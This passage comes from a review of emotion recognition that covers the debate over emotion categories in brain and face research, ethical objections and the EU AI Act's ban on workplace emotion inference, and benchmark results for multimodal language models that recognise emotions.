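3. They sorted every person's scans into the same number of groups, 27 in the main analysis, a number taken from an earlier study of the ratings.

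Westlin and colleagues, again including Barrett, reanalysed the scans. They compressed each person's whole-brain data separately, without using the emotion ratings to select parts of it, and used a statistical criterion to set the number of groups, which ranged from 11 to 14 depending on the person. The groups were fairly stable when they repeated the procedure, but had almost no relation to the emotion ratings. On a scale from 0 (no shared information) to 1 (complete dependence), the relation averaged about 0.01. But the ratings were still averages of other people's answers, so the comparison could have missed a link with what each participant felt.

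The researchers also report that groups from different people had an average of only 7.3% of their clips in common, but this is weak evidence of disagreement. Even if two people's clips fell into exactly the same 12 groups, the average would be about 8%, because each group would overlap completely with one of the other person's groups and not at all with the remaining 11. A better sign is that, for two of the five people, no group shared even 40% of its clips with any group from someone else.

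The reanalysis shows that the original finding depended on choices made before anyone looked for groups, but it is much less convincing as evidence that the brain lacks emotion categories. The new groups were also almost unrelated to ratings of how pleasant or arousing the clips were, and to 73 ratings of their content. A viewer's brain must respond in some way to what is on the screen, so a method that finds almost no trace of that response may be picking up something else, such as changes in alertness during a long scan, and could miss emotion categories too.

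### Whether machine learning can settle it

Northeastern Global News reported in November 2026 that scientists had hoped AI would end the debate about emotion categories. In a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and her co-authors argue that machine learning has instead reproduced researchers' assumptions. A program trained on six emotion labels will sort every face into those six, however badly they fit, and researchers may then take its accuracy as evidence for the labels. Campolo made a similar argument about the early face programs.

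This criticism is right about what accuracy can prove, but supervised programs can still fail. If emotion labels had no relation to what faces do, a program could not predict them for new people better than by guessing. Programs do beat guessing, even on difficult recordings, which shows that the labels follow some visible or audible pattern. Their success does not show that these labels work better than another set would, and where observers supplied the labels, it reveals little about what anyone felt.

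An analysis without labels still depends on assumptions. Westlin and colleagues, like Horikawa's team, had to decide how to compress the scans and what kind of groups to look for. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* (2025) presents a more hopeful view of what larger and more natural datasets could contribute. For the dispute about faces, the most useful datasets would combine recordings from daily life with people's own reports of their feelings and a record of the situation. Researchers could then test whether a link between face and feeling learned in some situations holds in others. Basic emotion theory predicts that much of it will hold, while constructionists predict that much of it will not.

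The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Basic emotion theorists accept that people in the same emotion make different faces, and that culture and context affect expression. Constructionists accept that the predicted faces occur more often than chance and that faces are important in communication. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an online essay, proposes that each side is right about a different part of the brain. The hypothalamus and brainstem would produce some innate behaviours, while the cortex would learn the concepts people use to name and understand emotions. An innate tendency to make a certain face could then exist without matching any one emotion word.

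### What follows for systems that use context

Neither theory gives much support to a product that reads emotions from faces alone. Many developers now want to add information about the situation, and the earlier calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose someone has just been insulted, and people are angry in half of such moments. With the same scowling rates as before, the probability that a scowling person is angry rises from 28% to 78%. But even without a scowl, the probability of anger is 42%, so most of the system's information comes from the insult.

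That calculation assumes that people scowl at the same rates in every situation. Basic emotion theorists would assume something similar, treating context as extra evidence to combine with a signal whose meaning stays much the same. Constructionists would expect the rates to change with the situation. During a difficult exam, for instance, students might scowl in 35% of moments whether they were angry or not. A scowl would then provide no information about anger, and a system that used rates from other situations would make systematic mistakes. If the constructionists are right, developers need data from each kind of situation where they intend to use the product, and perhaps from each user.

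Context can also make a system look better at recognizing emotions than it is. A program that labels everyone at a funeral "sad" will often be right, even without a camera, but it will be wrong about a mourner who feels mainly relief. Developers can check for this by running the system with the face visible and then hidden, and comparing both sets of results with people's own reports of how they felt. If hiding the face makes little difference to accuracy, the system is predicting how people usually feel in that situation.

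## Ethical objections, withdrawals and law, 2018 to 2026

Critics of emotion recognition argue that the systems do not work well enough to justify decisions about people, and that some uses would be wrong even if the systems worked perfectly. Better evidence could answer the first objection, but greater accuracy would make the second more serious, because an employer who can reliably detect boredom learns more about staff than one who is guessing.

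### The call for a ban

The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, did much to bring the first objection to public attention. In 2018 it compared emotion recognition to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull, as Biometric Update reported in *AI Now Institute calls for regulation of facial recognition*. A year later, in *AI Now 2019 Report*, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) called on governments to ban the technology from important decisions, such as those about hiring, insurance prices, patients' pain and students' performance. They cited its "contested scientific foundations" in the recommendation, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces.

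Kate Crawford repeated the call in her 2021 *Nature* article *Time to regulate AI that interprets human emotions*. One of her examples was 4 Little Trees, a Hong Kong program that classified children's expressions while they did schoolwork. She compared such products to the polygraph, which American agencies used for decades before federal law restricted it. She asked for protection from "unproven uses" in education, health care, employment and criminal justice, a demand that a company could have met by proving its product accurate.

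The designer of an emotion recogniser has to choose a theory of what emotions are and a kind of data to stand in for them. In *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey argued that these choices shape a system's social effects, and that nobody should accept its output as the truth about someone's feelings just because computer scientists say it is. For example, a designer who believes that a scowl reveals anger has less reason to ask the person about it than one who believes that its meaning depends on the situation.

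### Objections that would survive a perfect system

People normally have some control over which feelings they reveal, but a sensor may pick up signs that they cannot hide. Picard had replied to this objection in 2003 that people read one another's moods all the time. But a colleague who notices that someone is upset will probably forget the details, whereas an employer can store a sensor's readings, search a year of them and pass them to a manager who has never met the person.

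Consent, the usual answer to privacy concerns, works only if people can refuse. A job applicant who declines an automated video interview may lose the chance of the job. Passers-by may not know that a camera is analysing their faces.

The same imbalance affects people after they are hired. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, who saw the technology as a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers concluded that it could also enforce emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's feelings as part of a job, as flight attendants do when they stay cheerful with rude passengers. Workers might also fake the expected emotions to keep their real ones private. Monitoring would then add to their work and make the readings less informative.

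Fifteen interviews cannot show how common such views are. In a study published the same year, Shanley Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues surveyed 395 people in the United States. About a third saw no benefit to themselves from emotion recognition at work. About half raised concerns about privacy, which apply even to accurate systems, and about a third feared that employers would accept incorrect readings without question.

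Manipulation, which Picard had named in 1995 as the worst likely outcome, requires much less accuracy than hiring does, because an advertiser only needs to know how an audience reacts on average. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021) lists uses such as analysing shoppers' emotions and tailoring messages to a person's mood.

Companies can also look for vulnerable moments without a camera. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on an internal Facebook document describing how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook denied offering tools that targeted people by their emotional state.

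### Consent, disability and standards

Picard's main answer to these objections has been to give users control. In 2004 she and Carson Reynolds suggested that designers and users agree on an "ethical contract" covering what a system senses and what happens to the data. Like her earlier proposal that computers show users what they infer, this works best when people own the device, because an employer who buys the software controls both the data and the terms of the contract.

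A complete ban would also remove tools that some disabled people want, such as the stress monitors and aids for interpreting other people's faces that appealed to autistic people in earlier studies. These tools raise different privacy problems, because a stress monitor measures its user, while an aid that labels facial expressions measures other people, who may not have agreed to it.

In 2024, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published a standard, IEEE 7014, on "emulated empathy", meaning systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotional states. It sets out ethical issues for designers to consider and practices for them to follow. The standard is voluntary, so employers who find it too restrictive can choose a supplier that doesn't follow it.

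### What companies withdrew

Some companies turned down business before any law required them to. Rana el Kaliouby, who founded Affectiva with Picard, has said that the company refused a $40 million investment connected with an intelligence agency because it did not want its technology used for surveillance.

In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, which sells video interviews to employers. EPIC has also called for bans on emotion recognition. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments. It said language analysis had improved so much that the visual data no longer added significant value. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told *Wired* that the feature "wasn't worth the concern". HireVue did not concede that the practice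 had been wrong, and it continued to score what applicants said.

Microsoft came closer to accepting the critics' case. In June 2022 it announced that its face service would no longer infer emotions, and it gave existing customers a year to stop using the feature. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, doubts about whether inferences hold across regions and groups of people, and concerns about privacy. Microsoft had previously told customers that particular expressions communicated emotions universally. But it kept the capability for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

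Amazon continued to offer emotion labels but warned in its documentation that they described only the appearance of a face, not the person's internal state. In 2024 *Wired* reported that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, had used Amazon's software in trials to estimate passengers' age, sex and emotions from station cameras. The report was based on documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The documents suggested that the data could help to measure satisfaction and increase advertising revenue.

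Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already warned organisations about this kind of use. In the ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022), deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner said of the products, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He had not seen any emotion technology that complied with data protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO warns against using biometrics for ‘emotional analysis’* reported that the regulator also called such analysis "pseudo-scientific". The ICO threatened to investigate organisations that acted irresponsibly but did not ban the technology.

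### The EU AI Act

The European Union went further in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not ban emotion recognition at work, as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes. The EU's data protection authorities had called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted to prohibit it everywhere except for specified purposes such as health and research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

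Article 3(39) of the EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Biometric data describes a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, heartbeat, way of walking or typing rhythm. The Act applies three main sets of rules to these systems.

| Rule | Where it applies | In force from | Maximum fine |
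|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duty to tell people | Emotion recognition systems in general, with an exception for some crime-related uses | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties | Emotion recognition systems that the Act does not ban | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

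For large companies the limit is whichever amount is higher, so the percentages matter once turnover exceeds €500 million.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments did not suspend the existing bans, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

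When the high-risk duties apply, suppliers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, document how the system works, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. This could require suppliers to produce some of the evidence that buyers have lacked. But a system on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Under the amendments, a supplier can also sell new copies of the old design without complying. Public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030 for the systems they use.

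General-purpose AI models may also fall under the high-risk rules. Under draft guidance described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, suppliers that want to avoid the extra duties should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts.

### Where the Commission draws the line

The Act's preamble gives both kinds of objection as reasons for the ban. It cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which closely match three of the four tests in the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education.

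The preamble's reasons do not fully explain the limits of the ban. Technology that is too unreliable for a supermarket manager to use on staff is also too unreliable for a guard to use on shoppers. Police and border officers have more power over people than most employers do, yet the ban does not cover their use of it on the public. The EU had funded iBorderCtrl, which tested an automated interviewer designed to detect lies in travellers' faces. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains that the duty to inform people has an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, so people may not learn about some police uses.

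The examples below come from the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025.

| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A supermarket tracks whether its employees look happy | Yes |
| A bank looks for customers who seem about to commit a robbery | No, if it does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards |
| An employer uses emotion recognition on job applicants | Yes |
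| A school requires pupils to use a language app that infers emotions | Yes |
| Someone uses the same app outside school | No |
| A university tracks students' eyes in an online exam to detect cheating | No, unless the system also infers emotions such as anxiety |
| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | No |
| An employer looks for signs of burnout or depression | Yes |
| An autistic employee uses a system that helps them understand colleagues | No, under the medical exception |
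| An employer monitors stress in people operating dangerous machines | No, if this is strictly necessary and the data has no other use |

These rules affect several systems that researchers have tested for teaching. An ordinary course in the EU could not include a version of AutoTutor that detected boredom from students' faces, though a pupil could still choose to use one at home.

The ban on inferring emotions does not cover counting smiles, because the system records a movement without inferring a feeling. Psychologists also distinguish facial movements from emotions, but the distinction does not address part of the workers' complaint. A manager who requires staff to smile 50 times an hour demands emotional labour whether or not the software labels them as happy. Other labour and data protection laws may limit such a scheme.

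The ban's medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *EU AI Act Explainer* (2025) says that employers need an explicit need, strict limits and safeguards, and cannot use the medical exception to monitor general well-being or stress. A therapeutic system has to be an approved medical device. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An employer who gave staff watches to monitor their stress for a wellness programme would therefore break the ban, even with good intentions.

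The definition covers intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission interprets the ban as covering both, while the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unclear, giving the example of software that detects from an employee's face that they intend to resign. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding, with authoritative interpretation reserved for the EU's Court of Justice.

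### Why text is different

The Commission's guidelines exclude from the ban systems that infer emotions only from the content of written text, because words, unlike typing rhythm, are not biometric data. If an employee writes "I can't take this any more" in a chat, software may label the words as despair, but it may not infer despair from how the employee typed them.

The exclusion follows from the definition, and the Commission said it wanted the ban to have a scope similar to that of the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The scientific objections in the preamble also concern bodily expressions more than words. A person who writes that they are furious has given direct evidence of their emotion, although they may be joking or exaggerating.

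The objections about privacy and power apply to text almost as strongly as to faces. An employer who analyses a year of messages that seem private for signs of unhappiness may learn more than a camera would reveal. Data protection law still applies to this analysis, but the AI Act's specific ban does not. It is less clear how to treat a system that transcribes a telephone call and infers emotion from the transcript alone, because the input began as a voice.

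### A call centre and a car

Suppose a call centre uses software to score how angry or bored its staff sound. The Commission gives almost exactly this example of a prohibited use, as does *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The ban also covers inferring an "angry attitude", so renaming the output would not avoid it. The centre could use the software for personal training only if the results did not reach the human resources department and could not affect anyone's appraisal or promotion. Employees would need some way to verify this, since the same score could be useful for both training and appraisal.

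If the centre scores its customers instead, the ban does not apply. Since August 2026 it has had to tell callers about the system by the time they are first exposed to it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out that giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful use lawful. The centre must still comply with data protection law and with the AI Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. The high-risk duties will follow in December 2027, except for older products whose design has not changed.

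CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center’s Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* imagines a bank customer who calls about an unfamiliar transaction, speaking quickly in a shaky voice. The software labels the caller "frustrated" and transfers the call to a team that tries to stop customers from leaving, so a frightened fraud victim could lose time. The notice at the start of the call would disclose the system's existence but would not correct the label.

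Scoring customers may be hard to separate from scoring staff. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* describes call centres in which a single program analyses and scores both sides of the conversation. To use it lawfully, a centre would have to prevent it from scoring staff. Hiding the staff scores from managers may not be enough, because the ban covers the inference itself. Even a program that scored only customers could reveal something about employees if managers compared how angry each employee's callers became.

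The EU's AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, so a car's drowsiness alarm is not an emotion recognition system. The Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace does not apply to the alarm, even if the driver is an employee, and neither do the duties specific to emotion recognition. This distinction fits the evidence fairly well, since researchers can check drowsiness independently but not anger.

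If the same camera also reports that the driver is angry, its use becomes emotion recognition, though this would not be prohibited in a private car. In a delivery van, the driver is at work, so the company would have to show that it needed the reading to protect life or health and that no less intrusive method would work. It would probably struggle to show this if the van could detect harsh braking directly. It could not use the anger scores to decide which drivers to promote.

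### Enforcement and rules elsewhere

National authorities enforce most of these rules, and the opening article of the Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the system as "highly fragmented and decentralized". The clearest example of enforcement predates the AI Act. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €700,000) over its use of software to analyse emotions in recorded customer-service calls, and ordered it to stop the emotion analysis.

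The Hungarian authority found that the bank had breached the EU's general data protection law in how it treated both customers and employees. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority gave particular weight to employees' subordinate position. The authority did not have to classify the voice data as biometric to find a breach. Data protection law can therefore cover some uses that the AI Act's ban leaves out, including scoring customers.

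American rules are more scattered. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews, explain how it works and obtain their consent. In Massachusetts, an applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS under an older law that bars employers from using lie detectors, alleging that a HireVue interview had analysed his face to assess his honesty. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, without deciding whether the software was a lie detector.

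In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require some emotion assessment rather than ban it. Companies whose chatbots imitate human personalities would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, and intervene if a user showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. A company that misjudged a user's emotions could miss a crisis and leave someone without help, or intervene unnecessarily in a private conversation.

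## Multimodal language models as emotion recognisers, 2023 to 2026

Earlier emotion recognisers could do only the task they were built for. A network trained to sort faces into seven categories could not explain why someone was laughing. A multimodal model takes in video, sound and text along with a written request, and answers in sentences. In their November 2026 survey, Wu and colleagues conclude that such models now compete with specialised emotion programs, and handle a wider range of tasks, when given suitable instructions or extra training. The survey lists seven kinds of recognition task, from naming facial expressions to interpreting sarcasm and estimating feelings from brain activity.

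### From a clip to a sentence

*AffectGPT* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that most of these models share. A user might upload a clip of a man complaining and ask what he is feeling.

1. A neural network called a video encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers that represent what they show. An audio encoder does the same for the sound.
2. A small network called a projector converts both sets of numbers into tokens, the units that a language model works with. These tokens do not spell anything, but the language model can process them in the same sequence as words.
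3. The question becomes ordinary text tokens, as does a transcript of the man's speech if there is one.
4. The language model takes in the whole sequence and produces its answer one token at a time.

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(R \mid V, A, T, Q) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(r_l \mid V, A, T, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{l-1})$$

Here $V$, $A$ and $T$ are the video, audio and transcript, $Q$ is the question, and $r_l$ is one of the $L$ tokens in the answer $R$. Training raises this probability for the reference descriptions of the training clips. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that begins by mentioning a trembling voice is more likely to name fear later, and one that begins with "angry" tends to continue with reasons for anger.

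Lian and colleagues' model, AffectGPT, combines the numbers representing video and audio before they reach the language model. This raised its average score in their tests only from 73.0 to 74.8 out of 100, which suggests that the language model could already do most of the combining.

### What free wording adds

In one of Lian and colleagues' examples, a man with his eyes and mouth wide open stutters as he talks about other people's prejudice. The clip's description includes surprise, nervousness and anger, with the prejudice as the cause of the anger. A classifier with six categories would have had to output a single label, and from the face alone that might well have been surprise.

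Free wording therefore lets the model name several emotions at once, and the man's words provide context that his face does not. The answer can also include reasons, which a user can partly check, for example by replaying the clip to find out whether the man stutters. But the model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of the answer, so they do not prove how it arrived at the emotion.

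To learn to write such answers, a model needs many clips with descriptions, which are expensive to write by hand. Lian and colleagues had one model describe the sound of 115,595 clips and another describe the pictures, then had GPT-3.5 merge the two accounts with the spoken words. The merged descriptions contained 2,932 different emotion terms. The researchers then discarded descriptions that disagreed with the majority vote of several conventional classifiers, which, along with some other checks, left 31,327 clips. The classifiers had learned from category labels assigned by people, so the old categories still influenced which new descriptions were kept.

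The same design scored 46.7 after training on a general collection of images and instructions, 58.2 with emotion descriptions written by people, and 74.8 with the filtered machine-written descriptions. Lian and colleagues think the human descriptions led to lower scores because people tend to note only the main clues. The new training clips also came from the same source as one of the test sets, which may have helped.

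### Scoring answers in free text

If the reference label is "happy" and a model answers "cheerful", a program that compares spellings will mark the answer wrong. Lian and colleagues' benchmark, MER-UniBench, avoids this by grouping emotion words in three steps:

1. It reduces different forms of a word to one, so "happier" and "happiness" become "happy".
2. It replaces synonyms with a single label, so "joyful" also becomes "happy".
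3. It looks up the word on an emotion wheel, a circular chart with a few broad emotions in the middle and more specific ones around them, and replaces each outer word with the broad emotion it belongs to. Researchers have not agreed on one wheel, so the benchmark averages the results from several.

Suppose the reference labels for a clip are "cheerful" and "angry", and the model answers "joyful, surprised and sad". Grouping turns both "cheerful" and "joyful" into "happy", so one of the model's three emotions is right, and precision is 1/3. The model found one of the two reference emotions, so recall is 1/2. The F1 for this clip would be 0.4, but the benchmark averages precision and recall over all clips before combining them into F1.

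Grouping emotion words stops a model from losing marks for its choice of synonym, but it discards some of the detail that free wording was supposed to add. "Content" and "cheerful" both count as happy, so a model that mistakes contentment for cheerfulness gets full marks.

MER-UniBench uses this method for one collection with detailed labels. Four others label each clip with a single basic emotion, and a model's answer counts as correct if that emotion appears anywhere in it. The remaining four test only whether a model can tell positive from negative sentiment. The final score is the average over all nine.

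| Model | Date of result | Input | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl, a general model | January 2025 | Video and text | 62.5 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | January 2025 | Video, sound and text | 64.2 |
| AffectGPT | January 2025 | Video, sound and text | 74.8 |
| AffectGPT-R1 | August 2025 | Video, sound and text | 80.0 |
| MER-R1 | June 2026 | Video, sound and text | 83.5 |
| EmoAgent-R1 | July 2026 | Video and text | 77.9 |

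All but the first of these are emotion-tuned models, which are general language models trained further on emotional material. The three newest also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same clip, a program scores them against the reference labels, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored highest. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) reports that this improved recognition of named emotions but slightly lowered scores for sentiment, because the rewards depended on emotion words. In *MER-R1*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave separate rewards for finding the right emotions and for leaving out wrong ones.

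*EmoAgent-R1* (2026) has the most recent result but not the highest score. Its underlying model takes images but not sound, so a fair comparison uses AffectGPT's score without sound, which was 74.3.

Some of the progress in the table may not be real. When Han and colleagues ran the earlier systems themselves, AffectGPT scored 72.0 and AffectGPT-R1 scored 75.6, both below the published figures. Scoring by hits also doesn't penalise a system for naming extra emotions. Using F1, which does, for the four collections with basic emotions lowers MER-R1's average from 83.5 to 73.1.

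### General models against tuned ones

The published comparisons on MER-UniBench leave out the large commercial models. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested some of them alongside emotion-tuned models in *EmoBench-M*, and later added results for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both from late 2025.

EmoBench-M has 13 tasks in three groups. The basic tasks include recognising emotion in acted speech and song, and sentiment in opinion videos. The conversational tasks use dialogues and presentations. The social tasks cover humour, sarcasm and explaining why an audience laughed. Most tasks offer a fixed list of answers. Three graduate students reviewed every clip. The researchers kept only those whose original label matched the students' majority choice, which removed many ambiguous clips.

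| Model | Input | Basic | Conversational | Social | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Video, sound and text | 69.3 | 62.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Video and text | 65.0 | 57.5 | 77.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Video, sound and text | 62.0 | 56.2 | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Video and text | 57.8 | 55.2 | 67.3 | 60.1 |
| AffectGPT | Video, sound and text | 47.3 | 50.6 | 33.9 | 43.9 |
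| Emotion-LLaMA | Video, sound and text | 36.9 | 30.7 | 54.1 | 40.6 |
| Guessing | None | 23.1 | 19.8 | 33.3 | 25.4 |

The general models did better than the ones tuned for emotion. But AffectGPT's average probably understates its ability to recognise emotion. It got only 18.5% of the humour questions right, although each has just two possible answers and guessing would score about 50%, so it was probably failing to give one of the permitted answers. On opinion videos, which resemble its training data, it scored 77.6%, close to Gemini 3.0 Pro's 79.8%. Tuning seems to have made it good at one kind of task but less flexible.

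Newer general models have improved modestly. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 61.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash 62.3 and Gemini 3.0 Flash 65.5. Part of the difficulty is one conversational task that requires a model to identify both emotions and intentions. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored only 14.6% on it, compared with an average of 66.6% on the other four conversational tasks.

### Sound or a transcript

A model that works from a transcript receives the words but not how the speaker said them. It misses more when the words themselves don't express the emotion.

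EmoBench-M's acted speech comes from RAVDESS, whose fixed sentences give no clue to the emotion. On these clips, Gemini 3.0 Pro, which received sound, was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% for GPT-5.2, which did not. Qwen2-Audio, a much smaller open model that received the sound but not the images, scored 71.7%. On opinion videos, where speakers express their views in words, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.0 Pro.

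Lian and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with AffectGPT by keeping the design the same and changing only the input. On MER-UniBench, the model averaged 60.1 with sound alone, 60.5 with faces alone, 67.4 with the transcript alone and 74.8 with all three. The transcript was the most useful single source, but the face and voice added a good deal. Call centre software that analyses only transcripts would therefore miss some information about callers, especially when they spoke politely in an angry tone.

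### Laboratory, in-the-wild and noisy recordings

In 2009, speech programs recognised acted emotions in a laboratory database far better than emotions in ordinary speech. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to look for a similar gap in multimodal models. The benchmark has 6,500 clips from existing collections and eight tasks, including separate ones for recognising emotion in the laboratory, in the wild and under noise.

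Each model chose from a list of labels and explained its choice step by step. GPT-4.1 then split the answer into steps, and GPT-4o marked each step right or wrong using the video frames, a description of the sound and the reference label. The recognition score depends only on the final label, and the reasoning score only on the other steps. To check GPT-4o's marking, five experts marked 373 steps from 100 answers, and their marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

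Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recognition score of the 20 models in the August 2025 results, at 39.3% over all eight tasks. The next table gives recognition scores for the three tasks relevant to the old gap.

| Model | Input besides text | Laboratory (9 categories) | In the wild (15) | Noisy (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Video | 22.6% | 36.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | Video | 21.8% | 26.8% | 27.8% |
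| Audio-Reasoner | Sound | 32.6% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| HumanOmni | Video and sound | 24.8% | 52.8% | 68.4% |
| Guessing among all categories | None | 11.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

Earlier systems recognised emotion better in laboratory recordings than in the wild, but 17 of the 20 models did the opposite, and 19 did best on the noisy clips. The number of categories does not explain the weak laboratory results, since the laboratory task had fewer possible answers than the in-the-wild one. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13% in the laboratory, 32% in the wild and 49% under noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had trained mostly on in-the-wild videos and did not adapt well to laboratory recordings.

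Another possible explanation is the recordings themselves. The laboratory task appears to rely on the acted conversations of IEMOCAP, whose raters often disagreed, so it is much harder than the Berlin database, which contains clear examples. Some of the benchmark's main sources for faces in the wild, such as DFEW and MAFW, consist largely of clips from films and television, in which actors want the audience to understand what their characters feel. The noisy clips are a different set, so the high scores on them do not show that noise is harmless. Researchers would have to test the same clips with and without noise to measure its effect.

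The tasks' order of difficulty is not stable either. GPT-4o was no longer available by 2026, so Han and colleagues used a Gemini model as the judge. Their score for each task averages recognition and reasoning. MER-R1 scored 57.3 in the laboratory, 49.6 in the wild and 72.1 under noise, and every other system they tested also did better in the laboratory than in the wild. Emotion-LLaMA, for example, scored 31.7 in the laboratory and 19.7 in the wild, whereas in the 2025 results it had scored 10.5 and 16.1 on the same combined measure. Changing the judge or the instructions given to the models can therefore change which setting looks harder.

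These results do not show that the gap between clear and everyday emotion has closed, because both kinds of clip contain acting. EmoBench-M allows a comparison closer to the old one, though it too uses actors. Gemini 3.0 Flash was still less accurate on emotion in conversation than on deliberate demonstrations of it. It correctly classified 59.6% of the single acted sentences from RAVDESS, with eight emotion categories, and 47.0% of the lines from conversations in the sitcom *Friends*, with seven.

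### Whether giving reasons helps

Many general models now have a "thinking" version, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. This helps a great deal in mathematics, but the evidence that it helps with recognising emotion is mixed.

On EmoBench-M, the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 60.6 and the ordinary version 62.3. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the thinking version averaged 53.9 and the ordinary version 60.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that these tasks depend more on perceiving and combining signals than on long reasoning.

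Zhang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, because models that gave more reasoning steps tended to have higher overall scores on MME-Emotion. But some of this link is built into the scoring, since half of the overall score is for reasoning and a model that gives only a label earns almost nothing for that half. HumanOmni, for example, had one of the higher recognition scores, 36.0%, but an overall score of only 18.1 because it gave no reasons.

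Han and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by testing the same model on the same collections, once answering immediately and once after reasoning. When it answered immediately, the model missed fewer of the right emotions but named more wrong ones. Before the MER-R1 training, immediate answers had a slightly higher average F1 on the emotion tasks, at 58.5 compared with 58.1. After the training, answers with reasoning scored higher, at 61.8 compared with 60.9. Both differences are small, so a user who wants only a label gains little from waiting for an explanation. Someone who has to act on the label may still want the explanation, since it includes details they can look for in the recording.

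### Describing a situation and perceiving a person

Language models do much better when the test is entirely in writing. *EmoBench* (2024) tested them on 400 hand-written multiple-choice questions about emotional situations, and the best model at the time scored well below the average person. A year later, Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported that language models outscored people on written tests of emotional intelligence. The two studies used different questions, so better models may not explain the whole change, but the 2024 result is clearly out of date.

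A high score on such a test does not mean that a model can recognise how a particular person feels. Suppose a question describes a runner who has trained for a year, loses a race by one step and smiles as she congratulates the winner. Most people would choose "disappointed". The question already includes what an observer would have to work out, namely the runner's goal, the narrow defeat and the reason for the smile, so a model needs to know only how people usually react.

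A video of the same moment might show a smiling woman shaking someone's hand. The model would have to detect that she had come second, infer that the race mattered to her, and identify any sign that the smile was forced. The written question is about what such a runner would typically feel, but the right answer for the video would depend on what this runner felt, and she may be delighted with second place.

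*Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these abilities in a benchmark built from 24 existing datasets. At the lowest level, a model must recognise an emotion from visible or audible signs. At the middle level, it must identify what the emotion concerns or what purpose it serves in the situation. At the highest level, it must infer causes and hidden meanings, such as why a speaker's feelings changed or whether a remark was sarcastic. Even leading models were inconsistent and had serious difficulty at the highest level.

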